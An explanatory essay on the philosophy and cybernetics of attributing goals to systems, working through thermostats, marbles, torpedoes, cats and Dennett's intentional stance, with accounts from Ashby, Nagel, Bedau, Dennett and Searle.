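# When is it justified to attribute goals to a system? Mappings, obstacles and the role of the observer

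## What attributing a goal to a system involves

To attribute a goal to a system is to describe its behaviour as directed at some outcome. People say that a dog wants to bury its bone and that a thermostat tries to keep a room warm, but few would say that a stone rolling down a hill is trying to reach the valley. Philosophers, biologists, physicists and computer scientists have proposed accounts of why the first two descriptions are justified and the third is not. They disagree about which features of behaviour matter and about whether a goal belongs to the system or to the way somebody describes it.

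The stone, the thermostat and the dog all reach a similar end from many different beginnings. A stone released anywhere on the slope comes to rest at the bottom. A heated room settles near the chosen temperature after a cold night or a mild one, and the bone ends up underground wherever in the garden the dog found it. They seem to differ in how they get there. Nothing in the stone varies with its distance from the valley, whereas the thermostat contains a part that responds to the air temperature and switches the heating on or off. The dog responds to far more than one quantity, and it can go round a fence or wait for another dog to leave. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take up a version of this puzzle from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, with a rock, a thermostat and a robot. They ask which principles could decide whether each has agency, roughly the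 capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. Any answer needs precise terms for the thing being described and for what it does.

### Systems, boundaries and mappings

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of regulation and control in animals and machines), showed why pointing at an object isn't enough to define a system. Suppose an experimenter draws a 40 cm pendulum 30° to one side, releases it, and records its angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30°, 10° and then −24°, on the other side. But when the experimenter releases the pendulum from rest at 10°, the next reading is 3° instead of −24°, so the angle alone does not determine the next reading. Ashby's remedy is to treat the system as a list of variables and to change the list until each state has exactly one successor. For the pendulum, the angle and the angular velocity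 are enough. The actual pendulum also has a mass, a temperature, a film of moisture and some bacteria on it, and somebody has to decide to leave these out.

A *boundary* is the line an observer draws between the system and its environment, and it determines what counts as input and output. If the boundary surrounds only the small box on the wall, the thermostat's input is the air temperature and its output is a signal to the furnace. If the boundary also includes the furnace and the room, the input is the weather and the output is the indoor temperature. In an example that Abel and colleagues borrow from the physicist Niels Bohr, an observer may count a stick that a person is holding as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.

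An *input-output mapping* is the rule that pairs each input or starting state of a system with its output or end state. Ashby illustrates it with a code that replaces each letter of the alphabet with the next one, so that CAT becomes DBU. This mapping is *one-to-one*, or injective, because different inputs always give different outputs. A reader who has DBU can therefore recover CAT. A mapping is *many-to-one*, or non-injective, if at least two different inputs give the same output. For example, the rule that keeps only the last digit of a number sends both 6493 and 13 to 3, so nobody can tell from the 3 alone which number it came from.

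In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) describes a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the chosen temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it as it is. Within that two-degree band, the heat can be on or off at the same air temperature, depending on what happened earlier. As with the pendulum, there is therefore no mapping from air temperature alone to heating. There is a mapping if the inputs also include whether the heat is already on. It is many-to-one, since a room five degrees too cold and a room ten degrees too cold both produce the output "on".

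A mapping covers a whole set of inputs, so an observer cannot tell from one run which kind it is. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) gives the example of a car. To conclude that the car drives itself, an observer has to see it arrive from arbitrary starting places and through varying traffic, not just make a single trip.

### Entropy

*Entropy* is a measure, in bits, of how uncertain a system's state is under a given description. If the possible states have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is

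$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

With eight equally likely states, every probability is 1/8 and $\log_2(1/8) = -3$, so $H = 8 \times \tfrac{1}{8} \times 3 = 3$ bits. Three well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find the state. If one state is certain, its probability is 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0 bits and no questions are needed. When all the states are equally likely, the formula reduces to the logarithm of their number, which Ashby calls *variety*. In one of his exercises, a farmer can distinguish eight breeds of chick (3 bits) and his wife can distinguish only the sexes (1 bit), so together they can sort the chicks into sixteen classes (4 bits).

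A mapping lowers entropy exactly when it merges states that each had some chance of occurring. A one-to-one mapping only relabels the eight states, so the entropy stays at 3 bits. A mapping that merges the states in pairs leaves four equally likely outputs and 2 bits, and a mapping that sends all eight to the same output leaves 0 bits.

The words "under a given description" matter because entropy on its own is *observer-relative*, which means that a statement about it holds only given a choice made by whoever describes the system. Ashby considers a semaphore with two arms, each of which can take eight positions. A nearby observer can distinguish all 64 combinations. A distant observer cannot tell which arm is which, so "A up, B down" looks the same as "A down, B up", and only 36 patterns remain. If all 64 combinations are equally likely, the entropy is 6 bits for the nearby observer and 5.125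 bits for the distant one, although the semaphore is the same.

### Three mappings that are easy to confuse

"Many-to-one" is ambiguous unless the writer names the variables, and discussions of goals apply it, or its opposite, to at least three different pairs of variables.

The *start-to-end mapping* pairs a system's initial state with its final state. Samengo uses this mapping when she proposes that goal-directed systems take many initial states to few final ones. For example, scattered nucleotides become one particular DNA sequence, and a ball anywhere in the stadium ends up in the goal. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) similarly describes a goal state as an attractor, on the conditions that a system that enters its goal stays there permanently and does not later acquire a different goal. Stones from many parts of a slope also end up on the valley floor and stay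 there, so neither proposal alone explains why people don't say that a stone has a goal.

The *disturbance-to-response mapping* pairs each thing that pushes a system off course with what the system does about it. It matters most for *regulation*, which means keeping a variable within a chosen range despite disturbances. Ashby's example is a water bath that a thermostat holds between 36°C and 37°C while people pour in cold water, let in draughts and drop in cold objects. In a simplified case, three disturbances would cool the bath by one, two and three degrees, and the heater exactly makes up the loss each time. The mapping from disturbance to heat supplied is then one-to-one, so anybody who reads the heater's meter can work out which disturbance occurred. But the mapping from disturbance to final temperature is many-to-one, because the thermometer shows the same figure each time. Since both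 mappings describe the same bath, somebody who hears only that "the bath's mapping is one-to-one" could easily conclude that it does not bring different situations to the same end.

The *world-state mapping* pairs the complete state of the world now with its complete state later. Samengo takes the basic laws of physics to be reversible, which makes this mapping one-to-one, so a full specification of every particle today fixes what every particle was doing yesterday. This is equally true of a world full of dogs and a world containing only stones, so the one-to-one property alone cannot distinguish them. It is also compatible with a many-to-one mapping from the initial to the final states of a smaller system, such as a dog and its bone, because information about the starting conditions that is missing from the system's final state may survive in variables outside the system.

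Samengo's wording adds to the confusion. She writes that goal-oriented behaviour is "in one-to-one correspondence" with an open subsystem whose entropy decreases. She means that entropy falls wherever there is goal-directed behaviour, and that an observer can ascribe a goal wherever entropy falls. In other words, one property is present if and only if the other is. This does not imply that any mapping is injective, and the start-to-end mapping she describes in the same essay is explicitly non-injective.

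### Useful, justified, or a fact

Someone who says a system has a goal may be making any of three claims. The first is that the attribution is useful because it helps people predict, explain or repair the system. The second is that it is justified because the evidence meets some standard for applying the word "goal". The third is that the system would have the goal no matter who described it, and even if nobody did.

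McCarthy distinguishes between justified and useful ascriptions of mental qualities to machines. He calls an ascription "legitimate" when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person. He calls it "useful" when it helps somebody understand the machine's structure, work out its past or future behaviour, or repair or improve it. He ascribes to a simple thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He considers this legitimate but of modest benefit, because anyone can understand a thermostat without it.

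The same language is more useful when a system is complicated or hard to observe. When the upstairs of his house grew too hot, McCarthy asked whether one thermostat wrongly "believed" that the rooms were cold or another wrongly "believed" that the water was. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve, not either thermostat, but the questions had guided his search. He prefers the most economical ascription that accounts for behaviour, so he ascribes no beliefs to a stone that neither changes nor does anything. A rolling stone does change, so a slightly different argument is needed against attributing a goal to it. "It rolls downhill" already predicts everything that "it wants to reach the valley" would.

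Some researchers hold that attributing goals to a system is justified when it is useful. This is the usual reading of Dennett's *intentional stance*, his name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. However, *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) warns that people can call a system an agent because of its outward performance even when its inner processes are quite unlike those of genuine agency. If having a goal requires a particular kind of inner process, attributing a goal to a system could predict its behavior very well and still be wrong.

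The sharpest disagreement is over whether a system has goals as a matter of fact. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, hold that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a modelling framework fits a system, not any objective property of the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) gives a mathematical reason for caution, since its definitions allow several different attributions of goals and beliefs to fit the same behaviour. *A Matter of Time* (2026) supports the opposite view. It holds that an outside observer or designer usually sets the goal of a non-living machine, as with the dial of a thermostat, but that an autonomous organisation generates its own most basic goal, which is to become and remain viable. If that is right, the dog has at least one goal whether or not anyone describes it.

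An observer-relative claim can still be true or false. The semaphore shows 36 patterns to the distant observer, and a distant observer who counts 40 has miscounted. A goal attribution could likewise depend on a boundary and a set of variables, and be plainly true or false once somebody has fixed them.

Attributing a goal to a system only describes its behaviour as directed at an outcome. It does not claim that the system has feelings, even though a sentence like "The dog wants to bury its bone" suggests an experience of wanting. McCarthy insists on ascribing mental qualities one at a time instead of as a bundle called "mind". His thermostat has a goal but no beliefs about its own beliefs, no understanding of the concept "too cold", and no love or hate. In creatures that are aware of something, the goal may differ from what they are aware of. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned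 to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow, and an astronaut who believes that she is flying to the Evening Star when her destination is Venus. A conscious desire can also occur without goal-directed behaviour, as when a paralysed patient longs for a glass of water but does nothing to get it.

Four kinds of evidence bear on these questions, but none answers all three. Observations of behaviour, especially when the observer can interfere with the system, test whether an attribution predicts what the system does next, and so whether it is useful. They can also justify an attribution for anyone whose standard is behavioural, though *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behaviour can identify a particular goal only if one assumes full observability, a system that maximises its utility optimally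 and generalises perfectly to new environments, and an observer free to design those environments. Evidence about inner mechanisms matters to anyone whose standard for justification includes them, but it is hard to interpret because, as Rajcic and Søgaard point out, different systems, and even different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal by quite different means. Mathematical proofs establish what follows from a definition of goal-directedness, including how many goals fit the same behaviour. Such results can make it harder to defend the claim that a system in fact has a particular goal, but they cannot show that the definition captures what people mean by a goal. Experiments on people and infants reveal which cues prompt them to attribute goals, and can test whether doing so improves their predictions. However, when a person sees a goal in a triangle moving on a screen, this is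 evidence about human perception, not about whether the triangle has a goal.

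## Behavioural criteria: persistence, plasticity and obstacles

In 1890 the psychologist William James described a test in which an observer needs only to block a system's path and see whether it finds another route to the same end. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going round its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if somebody builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. Air bubbles rising through water keep to one path, like the filings, so whether they reach the air depends on accident, and if they meet an upturned jar, they collect under it and stay there. A frog under the jar explores, swims back down and escapes under the rim.

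James meant his test to identify mind, but experiments on frogs show that it is far from a test of conscious wanting. A headless frog will wipe acid off its right knee with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one instead. The physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that frogs without cerebral hemispheres could often still escape from under a glass bell. Later writers therefore dropped mind from the test and asked whether behaviour alone could define goal-directedness.

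### Negative feedback

In an early attempt at behavioural criteria, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, the founders of cybernetics Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) study an object's inputs and outputs and ignore its internal structure. They call behaviour active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when somebody throws a ball. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. They admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they don't think purposes are arbitrary. For example, a person who lifts a glass of water to drink chooses that purpose without choosing which muscles to use.

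Having a purpose in this sense is different from having a use. A clock is useful but does not move toward any final condition, and anyone can fire a gun at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in itself because it has *negative feedback*, meaning that the size of its error at each moment controls what it does next. A striking snake is a less clear case, since it moves too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it on the way. Rosenblueth and colleagues hold that purposeful behaviour needs a signal from the goal at some time, so the snake must receive one before it strikes.

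A homing missile passes this test, and so does a thermostat if the system's boundary includes the furnace that supplies the heat. The marble in a bowl, the pendulum and the river fail because their behaviour is passive. For example, when somebody pushes the marble up the side, it rolls back with the energy of the push.

But the energy requirement also excludes things it shouldn't. Rosenblueth and colleagues class the soaring flight of a bird as passive, so a vulture gliding towards a carcass would have no purpose until it flapped its wings. Without the energy requirement, it's hard to see how feedback alone would exclude the marble. For a small displacement $x$ from the bottom of a round bowl, the force that returns the marble is approximately

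$$F = -kx ,$$

where $k$ depends on the marble's weight and the bowl's curvature. An engineer who wanted a motor to hold a trolley at a chosen point could use the same rule, with $x$ as the error and $F$ as the force of the motor. The trolley has a sensor that measures $x$ and a motor that responds to it, whereas the marble has only the slope. Anyone who ignores internal structure cannot appeal to that difference.

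The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, criticised the definitions used by Rosenblueth and his co-authors. They define behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, so a still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. They also leave "correlation" undefined. If it means only that two things stand in some mutual relation, then a stone on the valley floor has reached a correlation with the valley. Taylor also doubted that anybody can identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo's run ends in a hit on a ship, a loud noise and the torpedo's own destruction, and it is hard to say what makes the hit the goal apart from the wishes of the torpedo's builders.

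In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to nearly everything in the original paper, including the idea that a system can reach a final condition. They imagined a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sensors and controls steered the car instead of a driver. They also pointed out that a weapon could pursue innocent people against its designer's intentions, so the designer's wishes do not determine the goal. Taylor answered that purposive behaviour involves belief and desire in a broad sense, in which a man whose chair collapses "believed" that it would hold him even if he never thought about it. On that view, the car without a driver would presumably have no purpose, however well it steered.

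The car example weakens the claim that every machine gets its goal from its designer, but it doesn't show how to tell which of a run's many results is the goal. One way to tell is to change the circumstances and see which result stays the same.

### A range of conditions

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite made this idea into a definition in the 1940s and 1950s. Behaviour has *plasticity* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting points or by different routes. Matthew Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) explains that these starting points include different environments as well as different places within one environment. Braithwaite called the set of conditions under which the behaviour reaches the outcome its *variancy*, and the wider the variancy, the more plastic the behaviour. The concept is still in use. In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj builds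 on it to define a kind of goal-directedness that he expects most physicalists to deny.

Plasticity helps identify the goal of Taylor's torpedo. Over many runs against ships with different speeds and courses, the torpedo's path changes but it keeps hitting the ships. Runs with a silent warhead are also needed to tell whether the goal is the hit or the noise that always accompanies it.

Plasticity does much less to exclude the marble, which returns to the bottom from every point inside the rim. A pendulum comes to rest at its lowest point from any angle. The river is even more plastic, because rain that falls on thousands of different slopes reaches the same sea, and the water flows round fallen trees on the way. Plasticity amounts to a many-to-one mapping from starting states to end states, which the rolling stone already had. Counting the starting states doesn't exclude the marble either,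 since it has infinitely many.

### Persistence

Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, required *persistence* as well, which means returning to a course toward an outcome after being pushed off it. In his definition, each part of a system can be in different states, and whether the system is in a condition G depends on those states. A *primary variation* is a change in one part that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is goal-directed toward G if, for some range of primary variations, the other parts change in ways that keep it in G or bring it back. The definition can also cover variations caused by changes in the environment. Ashby and Gerd Sommerhoff studied similar compensation in their work on regulation.

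Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, illustrates persistence with the blood of mammals, which stays at about 90% water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. In a simplified version, drinking adds water at a rate $I$, the muscles add it at a rate $M$, and the kidneys remove it at a rate $K$, so the amount of water stays constant when

$$I + M - K = 0 .$$

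If the animal drinks an extra 0.2 litres an hour and nothing else changes, its blood becomes too dilute. If its kidneys then remove an extra 0.15 litres an hour and its muscles release 0.05 litres an hour less, the changes add up to zero.

Requiring persistence excludes some behaviour that looks purposeful. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (Suppes, 2012) describes how Nagel used this requirement against the biologist Ernst Mayr, who defined goal-directed processes by the program that controls them. Nagel's counterexample was the knee-jerk reflex, which is controlled by such a program but lacks persistence.

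The thermostat and the missile pass Nagel's test easily, but so do the marble and the pendulum. The marble rolls back after any push too weak to send it over the rim, and the pendulum settles again after a gust of wind. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. Nagel conceded that, without a further condition, nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would count as goal-directed.

### Does independence exclude the marble?

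Nagel also required the variables controlling the system to be *independent*, meaning that, within limits, any value of one is compatible with any simultaneous values of the others. By the laws of mechanics, the marble's displacement seems to determine the restoring force. Nagel contrasted this with the Watt governor, whose spinning weighted arms spread apart as a steam engine speeds up, reducing its supply of steam. Any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms if the governor isn't connected to the engine, so the two vary together only because somebody built the engine that way.

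It isn't clear which variables Nagel thought must be independent. Bedau therefore tries several versions of the condition and adds one about how directly the disturbance causes the correction.

| Condition | Where it goes wrong, according to Bedau |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables affect the system | Admits a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature |
| At least two independent restoring forces | Admits a pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet |
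| At least two independent restoring forces that work in coordination | Excludes the kidneys and muscles, which each respond separately to the blood |
| The disturbing forces are independent of the restoring forces | Excludes most goal-directed systems, because their corrections match the disturbances |
| As above, except for links that the system itself creates | Admits the marble, because the link disappears if somebody shatters the bowl |
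| The link between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct | Admits a pendulum whose length depends on traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge |

The first condition excludes an ideal marble in a motionless bowl. But if the bowl is floating on a pond, the waves add another independent variable and the marble meets the condition.

In response to criticism, Nagel adopted the fifth version, which allows for links that the system itself creates. His defenders could answer Bedau that after the governor is disconnected, the engine still has a measurable speed and the governor's arms a measurable spread, whereas a shattered bowl no longer has a bottom for the marble to return to. But Bedau's point also holds for an intact bowl. In the equation $F = -kx$, the constant $k$ depends on the curvature, so the same displacement produces a larger force in a steeper bowl. The laws of mechanics determine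 this force only for a bowl of a particular shape, just as they determine the spread of the governor's arms only once the arms are connected to the engine. Nagel's requirement therefore excludes the marble only if the observer treats the shape of the bowl as fixed background and the governor's connection as part of the system.

The requirement also depends on what scientists know. According to Suppes, Nagel judged independence relative to the *known* laws of nature and accepted this as an honest admission about the state of science. Nagel had noted in 1961 that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because they believed each kind of thing had its natural place. He left open whether the distinction between systems with and without goals always has an objective basis.

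### Accepting the marble

Braithwaite and Nagel both allow degrees of goal-directedness, according to the range of disturbances a system can overcome. *Teleology* therefore asks why they didn't accept that a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, but less so than a homing missile. The ball returns only while it is inside the bowl, whereas the missile can follow its target over a much wider area.

In the biologist Daniel McShea's account, a larger field that surrounds a system directs it toward its goal. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) gives the example of a beetle guided by polarised light. Because the light extends over a wide area, the beetle can find its course from many places. If something knocks it aside, it is still in the light and can return. The field thus accounts for both plasticity and persistence, two criteria the theory takes from Nagel, without requiring an intention in the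 beetle or a designer. Gravity could be said to direct the marble and the river in a similar way.

The main objection to any account this generous is that it gives goals to almost everything. Twenty years before McShea's first paper on the subject, Bedau argued that such a concept would no longer distinguish anything. Treating goal-directedness as a matter of degree partly answers this, since a scale can separate a missile from a marble even if neither scores zero. Bedau's other objection is harder to answer. A defective system may persistently return to the wrong state, so on a purely behavioural account, a faulty thermostat that holds the room at 30°C would have 30°C as its goal. Explanations based on fields also have to mention something about the beetle to be complete, because the same polarised light falls on the pebble next to it and the pebble stays where it is.

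Bedau concludes that behaviour is not the right criterion for attributing goals. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance using an organ that contains a marble in a bowl. The marble moves exactly as it would in a kitchen bowl, but here it contributes to a goal. Bedau thinks it does so because its motion benefits the creature. Behaviourists can answer that the marble is part of a larger system, the creature, which is persistent because it rights itself when tipped. Bedau replies that size and complexity aren't enough, because a complicated solar system can contain a simple equilibrium system with no goal involved. This answers an appeal to complexity, but less clearly an appeal to persistence. The marble example does show that an observer who watches only the marble cannot tell whether it contributes to a goal.

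### Goals that nothing reaches

Braithwaite's account identifies a goal by the outcome that a system reaches. In 1963 the philosopher Israel Scheffler objected that much goal-directed behaviour fails. In his example (discussed at length in Tugby 2024, *The property of goal-directedness*), a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. If the hole is empty, no mouse can send the cat a signal and the behaviour cannot lead to a capture, yet the cat seems to be trying to catch a mouse. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a machine that chases a moving light overshoots, turns back too sharply and swings more and more widely until it misses altogether.

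When a system fails to reach its goal, it is also hard to tell what the goal was. Crouching is as consistent with trying to catch a bird as with trying to catch a mouse, and an observer who sees no capture cannot tell which the animal is trying to do. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals.

An obvious reply, which Andrew Woodfield considered in 1976, is that the cat's goal is a mouse if it *would* catch one that appeared, even if none ever does. Scheffler had already seen the problem that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream, although it isn't crouching there for cream. A more discriminating test would change what the crouching can achieve, for example by blocking the hole while the cat watches. If the cat then leaves, that is some evidence that it was waiting for something to come out.

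In other counterexamples, the cat would not catch the mouse. Tugby supposes that the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared, so the cat would lose interest in the mouse. A defender can repair the definition by requiring the cat's relevant psychological and physical properties to stay the same for long enough. But a bird of prey could keep all its properties and still miss because its prey casts confusing shadows. Another bird might aim to kill its prey but systematically wound it instead, so its actual and hypothetical behaviour would suggest the wrong goal.

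Woodfield's formulation allows for such cases by adding that the behaviour would reach its end if no obstacles were present. But "obstacle" is difficult to define. A list of everything that could save the mouse from the cat would be endless. If an obstacle is simply whatever prevents the outcome, the claim amounts to "the cat will catch the mouse unless something stops it". This is trivially true, and the same definition makes "the stone will roll uphill unless something stops it" true as well.

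A less strict reply is that the cat would catch the mouse in a suitable proportion of the cases in which one appeared. Tugby mentions a proposal of this form for properties such as fragility and calls it one of the more promising. It allows for occasional failures, such as those caused by a piece of salmon, but somebody has to decide which cases to count and what proportion is enough. Tugby explores the idea that goal-directedness is a real power of a system, directed toward an outcome even if that outcome never occurs. On this view, the cat would chase a mouse *because* it has the goal, and the chase is a symptom of the goal rather than what having it consists in. This accounts for failure, but it gives up on defining goals by behaviour. Behaviour can still be evidence of a goal, but how good that evidence is depends on the obstacles.

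### Which obstacles discriminate

Pushing a system off course is a poor test of whether it has a goal, because the marble and the pendulum recover as reliably as the missile. Moving the target is no better on its own, since the marble follows the lowest point of the bowl when somebody slides the bowl gently across a table.

James's jar is more demanding, because the frog can reach the air only by first swimming away from it. A marble in a small dip will not climb over a ridge to reach a deeper dip. A river blocked by a ridge gets past it only if enough water flows in for it to spill over at the lowest point. But a missile that steers only by heat would also fail, because it would fly into a hill between itself and its target, and an ordinary thermostat has no other way to warm the room if the furnace breaks. The detour test therefore separates Romeo from the iron filings but groups the thermostat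 with the marble. Tests that remove the usual means, as the amputation of the frog's foot did, give the same result. Passing these tests is good evidence of flexible pursuit, but they are too demanding as a minimum requirement for having any goal at all.

A misleading signal can make a thermostat fail, which distinguishes it from the marble. If a lamp warms only the thermostat's sensor, the heating stays off while the room gets cold. Similarly, a flare can draw a heat-seeking missile away from an aircraft. These failures are more informative than success would have been, because they show that the system responds to a signal that can be wrong. The only way to make the marble settle somewhere else is to tilt or reshape the bowl, which moves the lowest point itself. The multiple-goals problem still applies, however. Perhaps the thermostat's goal was only to keep its sensor warm, and the lamp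 helped it do that.

Overcoming any of these obstacles once proves little. James remarked that a bubble would have escaped the jar if it had started slightly to one side. Similarly, a clockwork toy that turns left whenever it hits something will get round a wall that is open on the left, and somebody who sees this once may think the toy was looking for a way past. If the experimenter tosses a coin before each trial to decide which side to leave open, the toy has a one-in-two chance of passing each wall. Its chance of passing ten in a row is $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand, whereas a creature that looks for the opening could pass all ten.

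The experimenter also has to vary the supposed goal. Romeo's climb over the wall is consistent with wanting to see Juliet, wanting to steal fruit or running from her relatives. If Juliet moves to another garden and he climbs that wall instead, the other explanations become less likely. Rosenblueth and Wiener recommended this kind of testing in 1950, and later experimenters have measured persistence and plasticity in organisms and simulations. But no series of trials covers every situation. *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, a forum post about AI alignment, defends studying goal-directedness through the range of behaviour it produces. It concedes that checking whether a particular system is goal-directed probably requires knowledge of its internal structure, because there may be no other practical way to find out what the system will do.

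## Philosophical arguments that goals depend on the observer

Every behavioural test relies on the observer's prior choices. Someone testing the marble has to decide whether the bowl's shape is part of the system, and someone watching the cat has to decide which failures to count. Some philosophers conclude that a system has a goal only under a certain kind of description. Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender of a view like this, though his version leaves less to the observer than people often assume.

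### Three ways to predict what something will do

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) starts with how people predict what an object will do. Somebody who takes the *physical stance* predicts this from the object's material and the laws of physics, as a cook does with a pot left on the burner. Somebody who takes the *design stance* ignores the physics and assumes that the object will do what it was built or evolved to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But this works only while the clock functions as designed. To predict what a clock full of liquid helium will do, people have to go back to physics.

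The intentional stance is useful when even the design is too complicated to follow. The observer works out what a rational agent in the object's situation ought to believe and want, and predicts that the object will act accordingly. For example, somebody playing chess against a computer expects it not to take a knight if it would lose a rook by doing so. Most positions allow many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are reasonable, so the player can ignore the rest without knowing how the program works.

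Dennett is willing to take this stance towards a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room is warm enough. He first allows it about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, then points out how little content they have. The same mechanism, connected to different equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in it makes its states about heat. Suppose engineers then gave it a way to see shivering people, enough knowledge of geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition would make the device harder to use for anything except heating a room, and would give people more reason to say that its beliefs were about heat. Dennett thinks real beliefs don't begin at any particular point in this series.

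Dennett also considers the objection that if successful prediction is enough for having goals, everything has them, even the lectern in front of him. If the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, it should rationally stay put, and it does. He replies that he already knew the lectern wouldn't move and chose its belief and desire to fit. In a contrasting example, somebody hears a woman on the telephone ask her caller, who is bringing the boss to dinner, to pick up some wine. The listener can predict something they didn't already know, that a car will stop outside within the hour and two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. Predicting this from physics would require calculating every turn and near-collision on the way.

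### Why this does not mean that anything goes

Dennett's answer about the lectern seems to make goals depend on what each observer knows. An engineer who understands a thermostat's circuit may learn nothing by attributing a goal to it, while a neighbour who doesn't understand the circuit might learn something. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict people from physics alone, as easily as an engineer predicts a thermostat. His example raises the question of whether people would then have beliefs and desires relative to one another but not relative to the Martians.

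According to Dennett, anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it would succeed is an objective fact. Suppose Martians calculate, without taking the intentional stance, exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he orders 500 shares in General Motors. They would still miss the fact that countless other movements, by him or by other brokers, would have had the same effect on the market. The mapping from finger movements to orders is many-to-one, and Dennett holds that only someone who takes the intentional stance can see what the movements have in common.

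jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on a forum about AI alignment, goes further and denies that there is any observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. In this reading, a system stops looking like an agent once somebody understands its mechanism perfectly. Dennett's Martians understand people perfectly in that sense, but he thinks that the pattern is there whether they see it or not.

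In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defines a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it bit by bit, even if nobody ever thinks of that description. His example is a picture with ten rows of ninety dots, where each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, starting with black, to form five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule takes far fewer. If a few dots are the wrong colour, the sender can add a list of exceptions.

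The entropy formula shows how much noise the bars can survive. If a machine changes the colour of each dot with probability $q$, the shortest code for the exceptions needs on average about

$$900 \times \left[-q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)\right]$$

bits. This comes to 73 bits when $q$ is 1%, 730 bits when it is 25%, and all 900 when it is 50%. At 25% there is still a real pattern, although a simple list giving the position of each wrong dot would be longer than the picture itself. At 50% there is no saving left, even for somebody who knows that the machine started with bars.

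Observers can differ in whether they notice a pattern, even though the existence of a shorter description doesn't depend on them. If somebody rewrites a noisy picture of the bars in base 16, the result looks random to a human reader, but a creature with different senses might spot the pattern immediately.

Dennett applies this to goals with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell is off. This rule determines everything on the grid, and in principle somebody could arrange the cells into a computer that plays chess. To work out its next move from the rule, an observer would have to calculate a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps. An observer who recognised a chess player could predict the move by looking for a good one.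 That prediction might be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might break the machine, but the shortcut would work for anybody who found it.

Astrologers also see patterns in what people do, but Dennett remarks that nobody has ever got rich by betting on those patterns, though some people have by selling them.

Dennett's definition of a real pattern is still generous. As the philosopher McAllister points out, data contain many patterns, so anyone who calls only some of them real has to explain how they can tell. The compression test also does not show which real patterns involve goals. "Water runs downhill" briefly describes the behaviour of a great deal of water without referring to a goal. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter standard. An animal gets food in many ways and in response to many different signals. No single chemical explanation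 is likely to cover all of this behaviour and nothing else, but saying that the animal wants food does. By this standard, the case for attributing a goal to an ordinary thermostat is weak, because one simple mechanism explains everything it does.

### Searle's distinction

The philosopher John Searle rejects Dennett's gradual path from thermostats to people. His argument relies on *intentionality*, the way a thought, a desire or a sentence is about something or directed at it. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he distinguishes intrinsic features of the world, which exist independently of any observer, from features that exist only relative to observers. A thirsty person's desire for water has *intrinsic* intentionality. The word "water" really does mean water, but only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. A driver who says that a carburettor "knows" when to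 enrich the fuel mixture is describing *as-if* intentionality, because the carburettor doesn't actually know anything.

So Searle agrees that the goals of some systems depend on an observer, but not that all goals do. For Searle, the "20" on a thermostat's dial has a derived meaning, and the thermostat only behaves as if it wanted the room at 20°C, while its owner really does want a warm room, whatever anybody says about her. Dennett doubts that anyone could fully separate the systems that really have beliefs and desires from those that are merely convenient to treat that way, except by decree. Searle's distinction gives no behavioural test, because in his view a machine could pass every test with walls and jars and still want nothing.

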